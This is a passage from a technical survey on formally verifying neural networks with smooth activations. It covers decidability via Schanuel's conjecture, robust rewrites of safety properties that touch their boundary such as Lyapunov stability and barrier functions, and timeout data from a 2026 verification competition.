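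2. List all systems f₁ = … = fₙ = 0, together with approximate solutions.
3. For each candidate, use Newton's test to prove that a nonsingular solution lies nearby, and compute η.
4. If g is smaller than 1/η in absolute value at that solution, it is exactly zero. Stop and report that the network reaches c.
5. In parallel, run the cell-splitting algorithm, which stops if M is below c.

The search in step 2 covers many systems because the obvious one, which sets the slope to zero, may not work. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 everywhere, so its slope is zero everywhere and this condition does not single out any point. The system x = 0 does, and its solution is nonsingular. Wilkie proved that whenever g has a zero, some zero of g is a nonsingular solution of some system of this kind, so the search eventually finds one.

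### What fails if the conjecture is false

Macintyre and Wilkie use Schanuel's conjecture only to prove that their algorithm stops, not that its answers are correct. According to Servi's description of their result for equations, if the algorithm stops, the equation has a solution, and if the conjecture is true, the algorithm stops on every equation that has one. Karimov and colleagues also say that the proof uses the conjecture only for termination. An engineer who gets an answer from such an algorithm can therefore rely on it even if the conjecture turns out to be false.

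A recent result makes this division especially clear. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, start from a short set of axioms:

- the usual rules for an ordered field;
- exp(0) = 1, and exp is its own derivative;
- every nonempty bounded set that a formula can define has a least upper bound.

They prove that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, these axioms imply every true statement about the real exponential field. A program could then decide any statement by listing all proofs from the axioms until one proves the statement or its negation. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so the program never gives a wrong answer. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that every statement can be proved or disproved. If it holds, then whenever a two-layer network exactly touches its threshold, this can be proved from the rules of elementary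 calculus.

The weak form is equivalent to the decidability of the real exponential field, so if Tarski's question has a positive answer, the weak form is true even if Schanuel's conjecture fails. Servi proves this equivalence and others, including one about how far from the origin nonsingular solutions can lie. An algorithm that bounds this distance also gives η, once we add a variable z and the equation z·g = 1. A tiny nonzero g then makes z huge, so a limit on the size of z gives a limit on how small g can be.

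Schanuel's conjecture implies the weak form but gives no formula for η. It guarantees only that a search for a provably correct η will end. The argument gives no practical estimate of how small 1/η is, and proving the conjecture would not by itself produce a usable verifier.

Guessing η is riskier than assuming Schanuel's conjecture. A program that treats every value below 10^(−100) as zero always stops, but it will wrongly report a touch if the true gap is positive but smaller. The algorithms above avoid this error by continuing until they have a proof. By contrast, Karimov and colleagues describe an algorithm for existential statements about integers with addition and the sine function that relies on the conjecture for correctness as well as termination, so it could give wrong answers if the conjecture is false.

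### Building Tarski's problem out of a network

So far the conjecture has appeared as a way to settle hard network questions. Isac and colleagues show that, for a large enough family of networks, the network questions are as hard as Tarski's problem itself. Their networks may use ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, and also NLReLU units, which compute

τ(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction of their proof rewrites a network as a formula with exponentials, as in the first section. The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using only linear conditions and these activation functions, and both constructions start from the logarithm.

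A network cannot run a sigmoid backwards, but a query can ask for an input a with σ(a) = x, which forces a to be the inverse sigmoid of x. For x between 0 and 1, the query asks for numbers a and b such that

σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x.

It follows that a = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting removes the term ln(1 − x), and adding τ(x) = ln(1 + x) removes the other unwanted term:

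a − 2b + τ(x) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for example, a is 0, 2b is about 1.0986 and τ(x) is about 0.4055. The sum is about −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). For x above 1, the single unit τ(x − 1) equals ln x.

Multiplication uses the rule that logarithms turn products into sums. For positive u and v, the query asks for a number w with

ln w = ln u + ln v,

and then w = uv. Isac and colleagues treat negative factors by changing signs, and zero factors as a separate case.

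The remaining obstacle is that nobody knows a general method for converting a statement about the real exponential field into an equivalent one that uses only "there exists", although an equivalent always exists. Macintyre and Wilkie found such a method for a restricted exponential and proved that deciding its theory is enough to decide the theory of the full exponential. Isac and colleagues use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), which they build by multiplying x by itself, taking a reciprocal through multiplication and inverting the logarithm.

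### Doing without NLReLU

The logarithm construction depends on NLReLU, because tanh is only a rescaled sigmoid. Without τ, the combination a − 2b gives ln x − ln(1 + x), and there is no obvious way to remove the last term. Isac and colleagues list a version without τ as a goal. They suggest combining separate decision procedures for arithmetic and for networks, although the standard method does not apply directly because the two theories share symbols. The 2023 work on network training mentioned in the first section needs only sigmoids, but its unknowns are the network's weights, so it does not settle the question for a trained network.

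Another route is to build multiplication directly from sigmoids. Let b be the number with σ(b) = 2/3, so that e^b = 2. If h = σ(a), then

σ(a + b) = 2h/(1 + h), and so 1/(1 + h) = 1 − σ(a + b)/2.

A query can therefore take the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2 using only sigmoids and linear equations. Other values of b and rescaling extend this to any bounded range of positive numbers. Reciprocals give squares, because

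1/z − 1/(z + 1) = 1/(z² + z),

and taking the reciprocal of this difference yields z² + z. Squares give products, because uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2. Finally, e^x is the number that gives h when multiplied by 1 − h, where h = σ(x). Every bounded statement about multiplication and exponentials thus becomes a query about sigmoid units.

Tarski's problem also involves unbounded numbers, but these can be expressed using bounded ones. In Servi's account of Macintyre and Wilkie's reduction, the exponential applies only to variables between 0 and 1, and all other variables appear only in polynomials. Each of these other variables can be written as a quotient p/q of bounded numbers with q > 0. Together, these steps suggest that the equivalence with Tarski's problem holds without NLReLU, provided that queries may contain exact equations and strict inequalities.

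These constructions need only one hidden layer. They do not contradict the decidability result for one hidden layer, because their queries use the same number both on its own and inside a sigmoid, and that result excludes such queries.

### Where the constructed queries leave the decidable cases

The earlier sections showed how to decide robust queries on bounded boxes when the queries have either as many equations as unknowns or no equations. The queries that encode Tarski's problem can violate each of these conditions.

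Boundedness fails in the logarithm construction because the inverse sigmoid of x goes to −∞ as x approaches 0. To represent x = 10^(−6), a must be about −13.8, and no fixed box for a covers every positive x. In the version with sigmoids alone, all variables are bounded, but the condition q > 0 removes one face of the box, so the box is no longer closed. In both versions, a false statement need not be robustly false. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is never zero, but it gets arbitrarily close to zero as x grows, so interval bounds on ever smaller cells never prove that it has no zero.

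Robustness fails when a query with equations becomes a threshold property. Isac and colleagues' reduction to a single output treats an equation f = 0 as two inequalities and combines them into

−max(0, −f) − max(0, f) = −|f|.

The query is then whether −|f| ever reaches 0, so every equation that has a solution becomes a touching case, as in the section on equations. Summing squares in the gap-bound procedure has the same effect.

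The logarithm construction adds one equation for each new unknown, so the difference between the number of equations and the number of unknowns stays the same. The separate case for zero factors can change that difference. For example, the ordinary equation x·1 = 0, with x between −1 and 1, is robust because x changes sign. In the constructed query, the product w must be 0, and the only case that allows this requires both x = 0 and w = 0. The two unknowns x and w must then satisfy three equations, x = 0 and two copies of w = 0, so a small change to one copy of w = 0 leaves no solution.

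As in the section on threshold properties, a false query is robustly false if it has no strict inequalities and all its variables range over a closed box. Interval bounds then eventually prove it false. Among such queries, only true ones still need a gap bound or an algebraic proof, because their solutions may be exact touches.

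## Which safety properties fall on the boundary

Only boundary cases need the algebraic proofs and conjectures of the previous section, so the practical importance of those proofs and conjectures depends on how often realistic safety properties are boundary cases. A limit on a network's output is a boundary case for only one value of the limit, which an engineer is unlikely to choose by chance. But exact symmetry, monotonicity and the usual stability conditions are boundary cases whenever they are true. Interval bounds can refute these properties but cannot prove them, so engineers have to replace them with slightly different ones.

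### Limits on an output

For a given network N and box, the property N(x) < c is a boundary case exactly when c equals M, the maximum of N on the box. M is often irrational, as it is for the network σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) from the earlier sections, and then no rational threshold c gives a boundary case.

Now fix the threshold and vary the network. Suppose the output unit adds a bias b to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Then

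N(x) = b + R(x),

where R depends on all the other weights and biases. Changing b moves the graph of N up or down without changing its shape, so M = b + max R. Whatever the other parameters are, M equals c for exactly one bias, b = c − max R.

The boundary cases therefore have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in the space of weights and biases. Every line parallel to the b-axis meets them in a single point, which has length zero, and adding up these lengths over all the lines gives a volume of zero. If training ends at random weights whose distribution has a density, the probability of a boundary case is zero.

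The same argument bounds the probability of a near miss. Suppose the density of b, given the other weights, never exceeds K. The margin is below ε only if b lies in an interval of length 2ε, an event with probability at most 2Kε. With K = 10, the probability of a margin below one millionth is at most 1 in 50,000.

Ratschan claims more broadly that most constraints built from inequalities and quantifiers are stable, his word for robust, and that "in a certain, realistic model" a constraint is stable with probability one. He cites his own 2001 draft for this. He adds that one could even regard the stable problems as exactly those that model real life in a meaningful way.

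These results show that boundary cases are rare, but they don't rule them out. Stored weights are rational numbers, which have measure zero among the reals, so a statement about almost all real weights may not hold for a particular stored network. Thresholds aren't random either, and people often choose zero. RSOLVER's *Program Termination*, a page from a constraint solver's manual, uses the earlier example x² ≤ 0 to illustrate constraints that the solver generally cannot settle.

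Design choices can make a whole family of networks touch the boundary of a safety property. Consider a controller that reads an error x between 0 and 1 and outputs −2·tanh(3x). It is designed without biases so that an error of zero produces no correction. It must never push in the direction of the error, so its output must be at most 0. Its maximum output is exactly 0, at x = 0, and would still be 0 if 2 and 3 were replaced by any other positive numbers. The measure-zero argument does not apply because the network has no bias to vary.

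Training can also push a network towards the boundary. If engineers minimise a network's error subject to M ≤ c, and this limit reduces accuracy, the best weights will often have M = c exactly. Real training only approximates these weights, but it still brings the margin close to zero.

### Classifying nearby inputs

A common requirement for a classifier is that small changes to an input x₀ leave its class unchanged. Suppose the correct class is the first, with score y₁, and let g(x) be the largest of the differences yⱼ(x) − y₁(x) over the other classes. The classifier is right where g is negative, and two classes tie where g is zero. If a tie counts as a failure, the violation query is

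∃x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r ∧ g(x) ≥ 0,

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the largest change in any single input, so that the allowed inputs form a box.

Let r₁ be the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with g ≥ 0, and r₂ the distance from x₀ to the set of inputs with g > 0. If r < r₁, the maximum of g on the box is negative, so the property is robustly true. If r > r₂, the box contains a strictly misclassified input, so the property is robustly false. If r₁ ≤ r ≤ r₂, the maximum is zero, so the query is a boundary case.

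Normally r₁ and r₂ are equal, because g changes sign where it reaches zero. The boundary is then a single radius, the distance to the nearest misclassified input. A radius chosen in advance, such as 0.03, would equal this distance only by coincidence. The bias argument also applies here, since increasing the bias of y₁ lowers g by the same amount for every input.

The exception is a tie that g reaches without crossing zero. The network K(x) = 25σ(2x) − 36σ(x) + 5 from the previous section gives an example. Let the first class have the constant score 1, let the second have the score K(x), and let x₀ = 0. At x₀, K is −0.5, so the first class wins. To the right, K rises to exactly 1 at x = ln 2 and then falls again. To the left, it exceeds 1 only when x < −ln 7. Every radius from about 0.693 to 1.946 therefore gives a boundary case. Such ties are unusual, since almost any change to the weights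 either removes the tie or makes g cross zero.

### Properties that touch whenever they are true

Some requirements have the form f ≤ 0, where f is zero somewhere for every network. The maximum of f is then at least zero, so the requirement is either robustly false (maximum above zero) or true and a boundary case (maximum equal to zero). Ratschan's example is x² ≥ 0, which is true for every x, but an arbitrarily small change can make it false, whereas x² + 1 ≥ 0 stays true under small enough changes.

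The table lists common requirements with this problem. In it, x and z are two inputs to the same network, and a and a* are two values of a protected attribute such as sex.

| Requirement | Formula | Where it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of two networks | N₁(x) = N₂(x) | At every x |
| Mirror symmetry | N(x) = N(−x) | At every x |
| Equal treatment | N(x, a) = N(x, a*) | At every x |
| Monotonicity | N(x) ≤ N(z) whenever x ≤ z | Where x = z |
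| Lipschitz bound | ∣N(x) − N(z)∣ ≤ L·∣x − z∣ | Where x = z |

**Equivalence and symmetry.** An engineer who compresses a network may want to prove that the smaller version computes the same function. Even for tanh(x) and 2σ(2x) − 1, which are equal by algebra, interval bounds never prove it. The robust replacement is a tolerance:

∣N₁(x) − N₂(x)∣ ≤ τ for every x in the box.

If two networks are equal, the property that their outputs differ by at most τ holds with a margin of τ. For the tanh example on [−1, 1] with τ = 0.001, slope bounds alone give a proof with just over 1,000 cells. Halving τ doubles the number of cells.

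The tolerance allows outputs to differ slightly, which matters when the output is a decision. If every score of a classifier may shift by up to τ, the predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same only where the top score leads the next by more than 2τ. In a control loop, small differences can also accumulate from step to step.

A tolerance works for symmetry as well, but engineers can often avoid verification by replacing N with the average (N(x) + N(−x))/2. This average is symmetric for any N, because replacing x by −x only swaps the two terms. However, the system must then run the network twice, and the average differs from N wherever N is not symmetric.

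**Monotonicity.** A lender may require that a credit score never falls as income rises. The network σ(x) on [−2, 2] has this property, but adding an arbitrarily low ripple to the curve would make it fall somewhere. The usual replacement is a condition on the slope:

N′(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

The slope of a sigmoid network is a computable function, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so the cell-splitting algorithm can bound it. For σ on [−2, 2], the smallest slope is about 0.105, comfortably above zero. The replacement condition on the slope is robust because it tolerates small changes in the slope. It may not tolerate small changes in the output, because even a very low ripple can have a steep slope.

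The slope condition excludes functions that always increase but are flat at a point, such as x − tanh(x) at x = 0. A tolerance, N(x) ≤ N(z) + τ, would accept this function but would also permit real dips of up to τ. Another option is to require N(x) < N(z) only for pairs with z ≥ x + γ, for some positive γ, but this proves nothing about pairs that are closer together.

**Lipschitz bounds.** Here too, a condition on the slope replaces the comparison of pairs: ∣N′(x)∣ < L on the whole box. With several inputs, the sum of the absolute partial derivatives replaces ∣N′∣ if distance means the largest change in any input. Only the smallest valid L remains a boundary case. For example, the slope of σ is exactly 1/4 at x = 0, so L = 1/4 is a boundary case, while L = 0.26 leaves a margin of 0.01.

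**Fairness.** One fairness requirement is that similar applicants receive similar scores. As a Lipschitz bound, this requirement has the same touching points and the same replacement. A version with fixed tolerances might require that inputs less than 0.01 apart never produce scores more than 0.05 apart. This form does not force the property to touch the boundary, because at equal inputs the scores differ by 0, well below the 0.05 limit.

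Equal treatment requires that changing only the protected attribute leaves the score unchanged. A tolerance on the score makes this robust, but decisions based on the score are harder to handle. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0. If an applicant scores exactly 0, the claim that changing the attribute leaves the decision unchanged is a boundary case even if the network ignores the attribute, because a tiny change could push one version of the applicant above 0 and the other below.

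A robust version requires that no applicant scores τ or more with one value of the attribute and −τ or less with the other. A network that ignores the attribute satisfies this with a margin of τ. However, two applicants who differ only in the attribute may still receive different decisions if their scores are close to the cut-off, where a small bias is enough to change the outcome.

**Inputs without bounds.** On a closed box, every true claim of the form N(x) < c has a positive margin. If the inputs may be arbitrarily large, this is no longer so. For example,

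σ(x) < 1 for every real x

is true, but σ approaches 1 as x grows, so adding any positive constant to σ makes the claim false for large x. Restricting x to at most 10 restores a margin of about 0.000045, at the cost of leaving larger inputs unchecked. Software can close this gap by clipping every input to the box before it reaches the network. The result then covers all inputs, but the system treats an input of 12 as if it were 10. Alternatively, the engineer can raise the limit to 1.001, which a single cell covering the whole line is enough to prove.

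### Lyapunov functions

Stability is the most studied property that touches the boundary by construction, and smooth activation functions are particularly useful for it. Consider a system whose state x changes according to ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x and f includes the effect of the controller. The state 0 is an equilibrium if f(0) = 0. It is asymptotically stable if states that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

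The standard way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a system with friction. Its rate of change along a trajectory is

V̇(x) = ∂V/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂V/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the equilibrium if V(0) = 0 and, at every other state in the region, V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a tanh network for V at the same time. They avoid ReLU units because the conditions involve derivatives of V, which do not exist at a ReLU's corner. Their method alternates between two programs:

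1. A learner adjusts the parameters by gradient descent to reduce the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over sampled states, plus V(0)².
2. The solver dReal searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. The learner adds any such state to its samples and continues.

The process ends when dReal returns "unsatisfiable". False alarms caused by the solver's tolerance are harmless because they only add training samples. Chang and colleagues applied the method to landing a drone, keeping a wheeled vehicle on a path and balancing a robot. They report that, compared with earlier methods based on linear or polynomial approximations, it verified that the systems return to equilibrium from larger regions of starting states.

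The difficulty is that V and V̇ are both zero at the equilibrium. Take the one-dimensional system ẋ = −tanh(x) with V(x) = x². Then

V̇(x) = −2x·tanh(x),

which is close to −2x² for small x. V̇ is negative everywhere except at 0, but it comes arbitrarily close to zero. Leaving out the single point x = 0 does not create a margin, because the remaining region is no longer closed.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that the computed intervals near the equilibrium contain zero, so the solver can't confirm the conditions however small the cells become. According to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium can then look like counterexamples.

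### Leaving out a ball

Chang and colleagues leave a small ball around the equilibrium unchecked. With ∨ for "or", their violation query is

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε ∧ (V(x) ≤ 0 ∨ V̇(x) ≥ 0),

so the ball has radius √ε. If V satisfies the conditions everywhere else, both V and −V̇ have a positive minimum on the remaining closed region, and the query is robustly false.

The solver's tolerance δ has to be much smaller than ε, as the one-dimensional example shows. The δ-weakening relaxes x² ≥ ε to x² ≥ ε − δ, and V(x) ≤ 0 to x² ≤ δ. Some x satisfies both relaxed conditions once δ reaches ε/2. With an excluded radius of 0.1, ε is 0.01, so δ must be below 0.005 to guarantee a proof. Reducing the radius to 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.00005.

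The published radii vary widely. Chang and colleagues say only that the radius should be orders of magnitude smaller than the range of the state variables. Kong and colleagues searched for quadratic Lyapunov functions for a pendulum and for a system with a time-varying spring force. They checked the conditions only at distances between 0.1 and 1 from the equilibrium, with δ = 0.05, so the unchecked disc has a tenth of the region's radius and one per cent of its area. dReal has verified a polynomial for the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, leaving unchecked only a disc of radius 10⁻¹².

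Chang and colleagues justify the exclusion by calling disturbances inside the ball "physically insignificant". This is convincing if the ball is smaller than the sensors' error, but excluding a tenth of the region needs an argument about the particular system.

Their abstract calls the controlled system "provably stable" once the solver finds no counterexample, but the query with the excluded ball proves less than asymptotic stability. Consider a single tanh unit with feedback:

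ẋ = −x + 1.003·tanh(x).

With V(x) = x², both conditions hold at every distance of 0.1 or more from 0. Yet 0 is unstable, because near it ẋ is about 0.003x, which pushes the state away. Trajectories settle at about 0.095 or −0.095. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which also leaves out a ball, acknowledges that its result can guarantee practical stability under suitable conditions, meaning that the state ends up near the equilibrium, but does not establish asymptotic stability.

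The state may not even stay inside the excluded ball. Suppose V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1. V reaches 1 at the edge of the ball, so a trajectory may leave the ball there with V = 1. V then falls, but the region where V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that extends to x₁ = 1, ten times the ball's radius. The state is only guaranteed to stay within this ellipse, so reporting only the ball's radius overstates the precision of the result.

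A rule with two balls gives a precise guarantee. Choose a radius R and a smaller radius r, and check three conditions:

- outside the ball of radius R, V is at least α;
- inside the ball of radius r, V is at most β, where β < α;
- outside the ball of radius r, V̇ is at most −γ, where γ > 0.

A state that starts in the small ball can then never leave the large one. Leaving would require V to rise from at most β to at least α outside the small ball, where V can only fall. The rule does not require V(0) = 0, which is useful because Chang and colleagues do not check that equation in their query and only encourage it in training.

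For a fixed r, the three conditions compare maxima and minima over closed sets and leave room for error, so a numerical solver can prove them. On a closed and bounded region, every Lyapunov function that meets the original conditions also passes this test for each R > 0, if r is small enough. A solver can therefore prove the guarantee for any given R, such as 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶, but no finite number of runs proves it for every R > 0.

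### Local analysis inside the ball

Calculus can often recover asymptotic stability by handling the excluded ball separately. Near the equilibrium, write

f(x) = Ax + g(x),

where the matrix A contains the slopes of f at 0 and g(x) shrinks faster than x. If the linear system ẋ = Ax is asymptotically stable, then for any positive definite matrix Q there is a positive definite matrix P with AᵀP + PA = −Q. Positive definite means that xᵀPx > 0 for every x other than 0. The function V(x) = xᵀPx then satisfies

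V̇(x) = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP·g(x).

Suppose the length of g(x) is at most k times the length of x throughout the ball, and let ‖P‖ be the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. If 2k‖P‖ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Q, then V̇ is negative at every state in the ball except 0. Both sides of the original inequality shrink like the square of the distance from 0, so dividing by that square leaves a comparison between two numbers, with a margin that does not vanish near 0.

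For ẋ = −tanh(x), A is −1, and P = 1 gives Q = 2. Within 0.1 of the equilibrium, g(x) = x − tanh(x) is at most 0.0034 times as large as x. Twice that ratio is 0.0068, far below 2, so the test succeeds. For the unstable example with the factor 1.003, A is 0.003, which is positive, so the test correctly fails to certify it.

Several recent methods combine a local argument with a solver. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses a quadratic function like xᵀPx inside the ball and dReal outside it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds a suitable quadratic part into V itself, so V decreases near the equilibrium by construction and the solver only has to check the rest. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) adapts the matrix equation to systems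 with random noise.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* replaces the vanishing inequality with a condition on second derivatives near the equilibrium. This helps in the one-dimensional example because the function −V̇(x) = 2x·tanh(x) and its slope are both zero at x = 0, but its second derivative there is 4.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an architecture that makes V zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, whatever the trained weights. Only the decrease of V and the containment of the region remain to be checked. A perturbation bound covers the inner ball, and a solver covers the outer shell. The experiments use both dReal and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds for many cells at once on GPUs. The perturbation bound and the solver together prove that every state in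 the verified region converges to the equilibrium, which a check that excludes the ball cannot prove.

These methods require the equilibrium to be exactly where the proof assumes it is. Adding 0.001 to the right-hand side of ẋ = −tanh(x) moves the equilibrium to about 0.001, so the system no longer converges to 0. The local test tolerates changes to f only if they keep f(0) = 0. If the system needs no control input to stay at 0, engineers can guarantee this by design, for example by subtracting the controller's output at 0 from its output everywhere.

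The local test also fails when the system is stable but A is not. For ẋ = −x + tanh(x), the equilibrium 0 is asymptotically stable because tanh(x) lies between 0 and x. But A is 0, so the linear part does not determine stability. The problem here is in the system itself, not in how the engineer wrote the formula. Multiplying tanh(x) by any factor slightly above 1 makes the equilibrium unstable, as it did with 1.003.

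### Barrier functions and invariants

Many safety requirements only ask that a system never enters a forbidden region. A barrier function B is a standard way to prove this. It is negative or zero at every possible starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it decreases along the trajectory wherever B(x) = 0. No trajectory can then cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. The violation query for the last condition is

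∃x : B(x) = 0 ∧ Ḃ(x) ≥ 0.

If the barrier is valid on a closed box, this query is false, and false queries of this form are robustly false. So a strict barrier does not produce a boundary case by construction, whereas a Lyapunov function does. For ẋ = −tanh(x) and B(x) = x² − 1, B is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1, and Ḃ is about −1.52 at both points.

The problem returns if the engineer requires only Ḃ ≤ 0. A frictionless oscillator with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ moves in circles around the origin. With B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, Ḃ is zero everywhere, so a state inside the unit circle never leaves it. But any force that adds energy, however weak, would make the state spiral outwards. Requiring Ḃ < 0 excludes this system, which is safe only if nothing disturbs it.

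The strict condition does not exclude robustly safe systems in principle. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that each of them has a robust barrier function, which can be constructed from a Lyapunov function for a set of states rather than for a single equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular training method will find such a function or that a network of a given size can represent it.

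A related proof method applies to controllers that act at fixed intervals. The engineer proposes an invariant, a set of states such as −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ v ≤ 2 for a position x and a speed v, and proves that a system starting a control step inside the set stays inside. This proof always includes cases that touch the boundary of the set at time zero, because a system that starts on the edge has not yet had time to move inwards. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) changes how the definition of robust safety treats time zero. It then proves that if the engineer supplies an invariant whose condition is robustly valid in the new sense, differential dynamic logic, a formal proof system for hybrid systems, can prove the whole system safe.

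## How near real queries come to the boundary, and what rounding does there

A limit on a network's output almost never equals the network's maximum exactly, but a verifier can run out of time even when the margin is positive. The earlier network N(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) has a maximum M of about 0.462117, and cell-splitting needs roughly 20,000 cells to prove that N stays below a threshold 10⁻⁸ above M. For a function with a similar peak and five inputs, the number is closer to 10²⁰, which is too many for any computer to finish, so a user with a ten-minute limit sees the same timeout as on a boundary case.

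A timeout never proves that a query is a boundary case, or even that its margin is small, because loose bounds and large numbers of inputs also use up time.

### Critical radii and timeouts

A classifier's margin shrinks to zero as the tested radius approaches the critical radius, which is the distance to the nearest misclassified input. For N, suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the allowed inputs are those within r of x = 2. N first reaches 0.4 at x ≈ 0.862, so the critical radius is about 1.138. The slope there is about −0.13, so at 99.9 per cent of the critical radius the margin is about 0.00015.

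Most of the available experiments fix a radius in advance and count how many queries finish, which is indirect evidence about margins. The largest count comes from an annual contest between verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark drawn from six convolutional image classifiers. To build it, its proposer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) timed out. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the same verifier had 45 seconds per query, and between 1 and 5 per cent timed out, depending on the data set. So at the radii researchers usually test, most queries are far enough from the boundary for current tools to decide.

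Timeouts become more common as the requirement gets stricter. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies image classifiers against changes to a few pixels, usually with a time limit of 30 minutes. It settled 99.8 per cent of the queries when three pixels could change, 98.8 per cent for four and 86.6 per cent for five. Some of the unsettled images may be close to their critical number of pixels, but the search also grows. A 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five.

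The same ambiguity affects *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), where the requirement applies wherever the network's confidence exceeds a chosen level. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, verifying one such requirement took 182 seconds at a confidence level of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out at 0.6. Lowering the level both brings in inputs closer to the border between two classes and enlarges the region to check.

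A larger radius does not always mean more timeouts. Among the six classifiers in the competition benchmark, those tested at a radius of 8/255 timed out on about 1.3 per cent of images, while two tested at 2/255 timed out on 6.6 and 14.3 per cent. Each network was tested at only one radius, and some networks are easier to bound than others.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) try to separate the causes of difficulty by estimating five quantities for each query, including the smallest margin among sampled inputs, the looseness of interval bounds and the number of input directions that affect the margin. For 16 difficult queries about digit classifiers, the gap between the sampled margin and the interval bound was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin, and they name loose bounds as the likely obstacle. In another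 benchmark, the hardest queries had more than 1,000 input directions that affected the margin. The diagnosis of loose bounds is uncertain because the ratio is also large when the margin is tiny. The sampled margin can also be far above the true one, since sampling may miss the worst input.

Troxell and colleagues also built 31 queries that are certain to lie close to the boundary. They computed the critical radius of a ReLU network by exact optimisation and tested radii slightly below it. With ten minutes per query, five leading verifiers answered between 19 and 27 of the 31 correctly. Each of the five correctly answered all 50 queries about a different kind of network, in which every layer shrinks the effect of a change to the input.

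### Sigmoid units in the 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, about 94 per cent. Four benchmarks contain sigmoid units, always together with ReLU units. The table compares the winner with PyRAT, which came third. Each time limit is an average, the benchmark's total time divided by its number of queries.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average limit | Queries | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
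|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted handwritten digits | 342,000–855,000 | 300 s | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 69 | 68 | 40 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 111 s | 194 | 194 | 163 |
| Object detection | – | 300 s | 72 | 66 | 50 |

The object detector's size is missing because its row in the competition's overview seems to be a copying error. The row lists at most 308 inputs, but the detector reads images of 52 × 52 pixels in three colours.

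The winner settled 400 of these 407 queries, a higher share than in the competition as a whole, so verifiers can evidently handle networks that include some sigmoid units. The evidence is much weaker for networks built entirely from sigmoid or tanh units, because the competition's overview lists none. Even the benchmark on Lyapunov functions, where tanh would be a natural choice, uses ReLU networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function and the motion of the aircraft. The benchmark's queries cover rings around the equilibrium, so they avoid the equilibrium itself, where the conditions touch zero.

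The margins in these benchmarks are probably not typical of engineering either. In the power-grid benchmark, the allowed disturbance and the threshold were adjusted by checking whether a simple search could find a counterexample. Other benchmarks exclude queries that were too easy to prove or refute. Adjusting a threshold until an easy search fails tends to push it towards the network's maximum. The earlier argument that boundary cases have probability zero depends on choosing the threshold without looking at the network.

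One benchmark contains 50 exact boundary cases. It encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, with an input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. A violation requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network makes y₂ positive at every input with a coordinate other than 0 or 1, and by continuity y₂ can't be negative at the corners of the box, so its smallest value is exactly 0. In the 50 puzzles that have a solution, a violation therefore exists, but raising y₂ by any amount removes it. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles in the benchmark. The solutions lie at corners, which a program can test directly, and exact methods for ReLU networks do not need a margin.

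### How the competition treats near misses

A tool that answers "violated" must supply an input as evidence. Earlier competitions accepted an input that missed the constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. Like the δ-weakening, this tolerance changes the question, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input, which must lie inside the original box. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software on a CPU and compare the computed output with the threshold. For a violation query N(x) ≥ c, there are three outcomes:

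- If the computed output is at least c, the answer is correct, and tools that answered "holds" are wrong.
- If the output falls short of c by at most 10⁻⁴, the answer earns full points but does not count against tools that answered "holds".
- If the output falls short by more than that, the answer is wrong.

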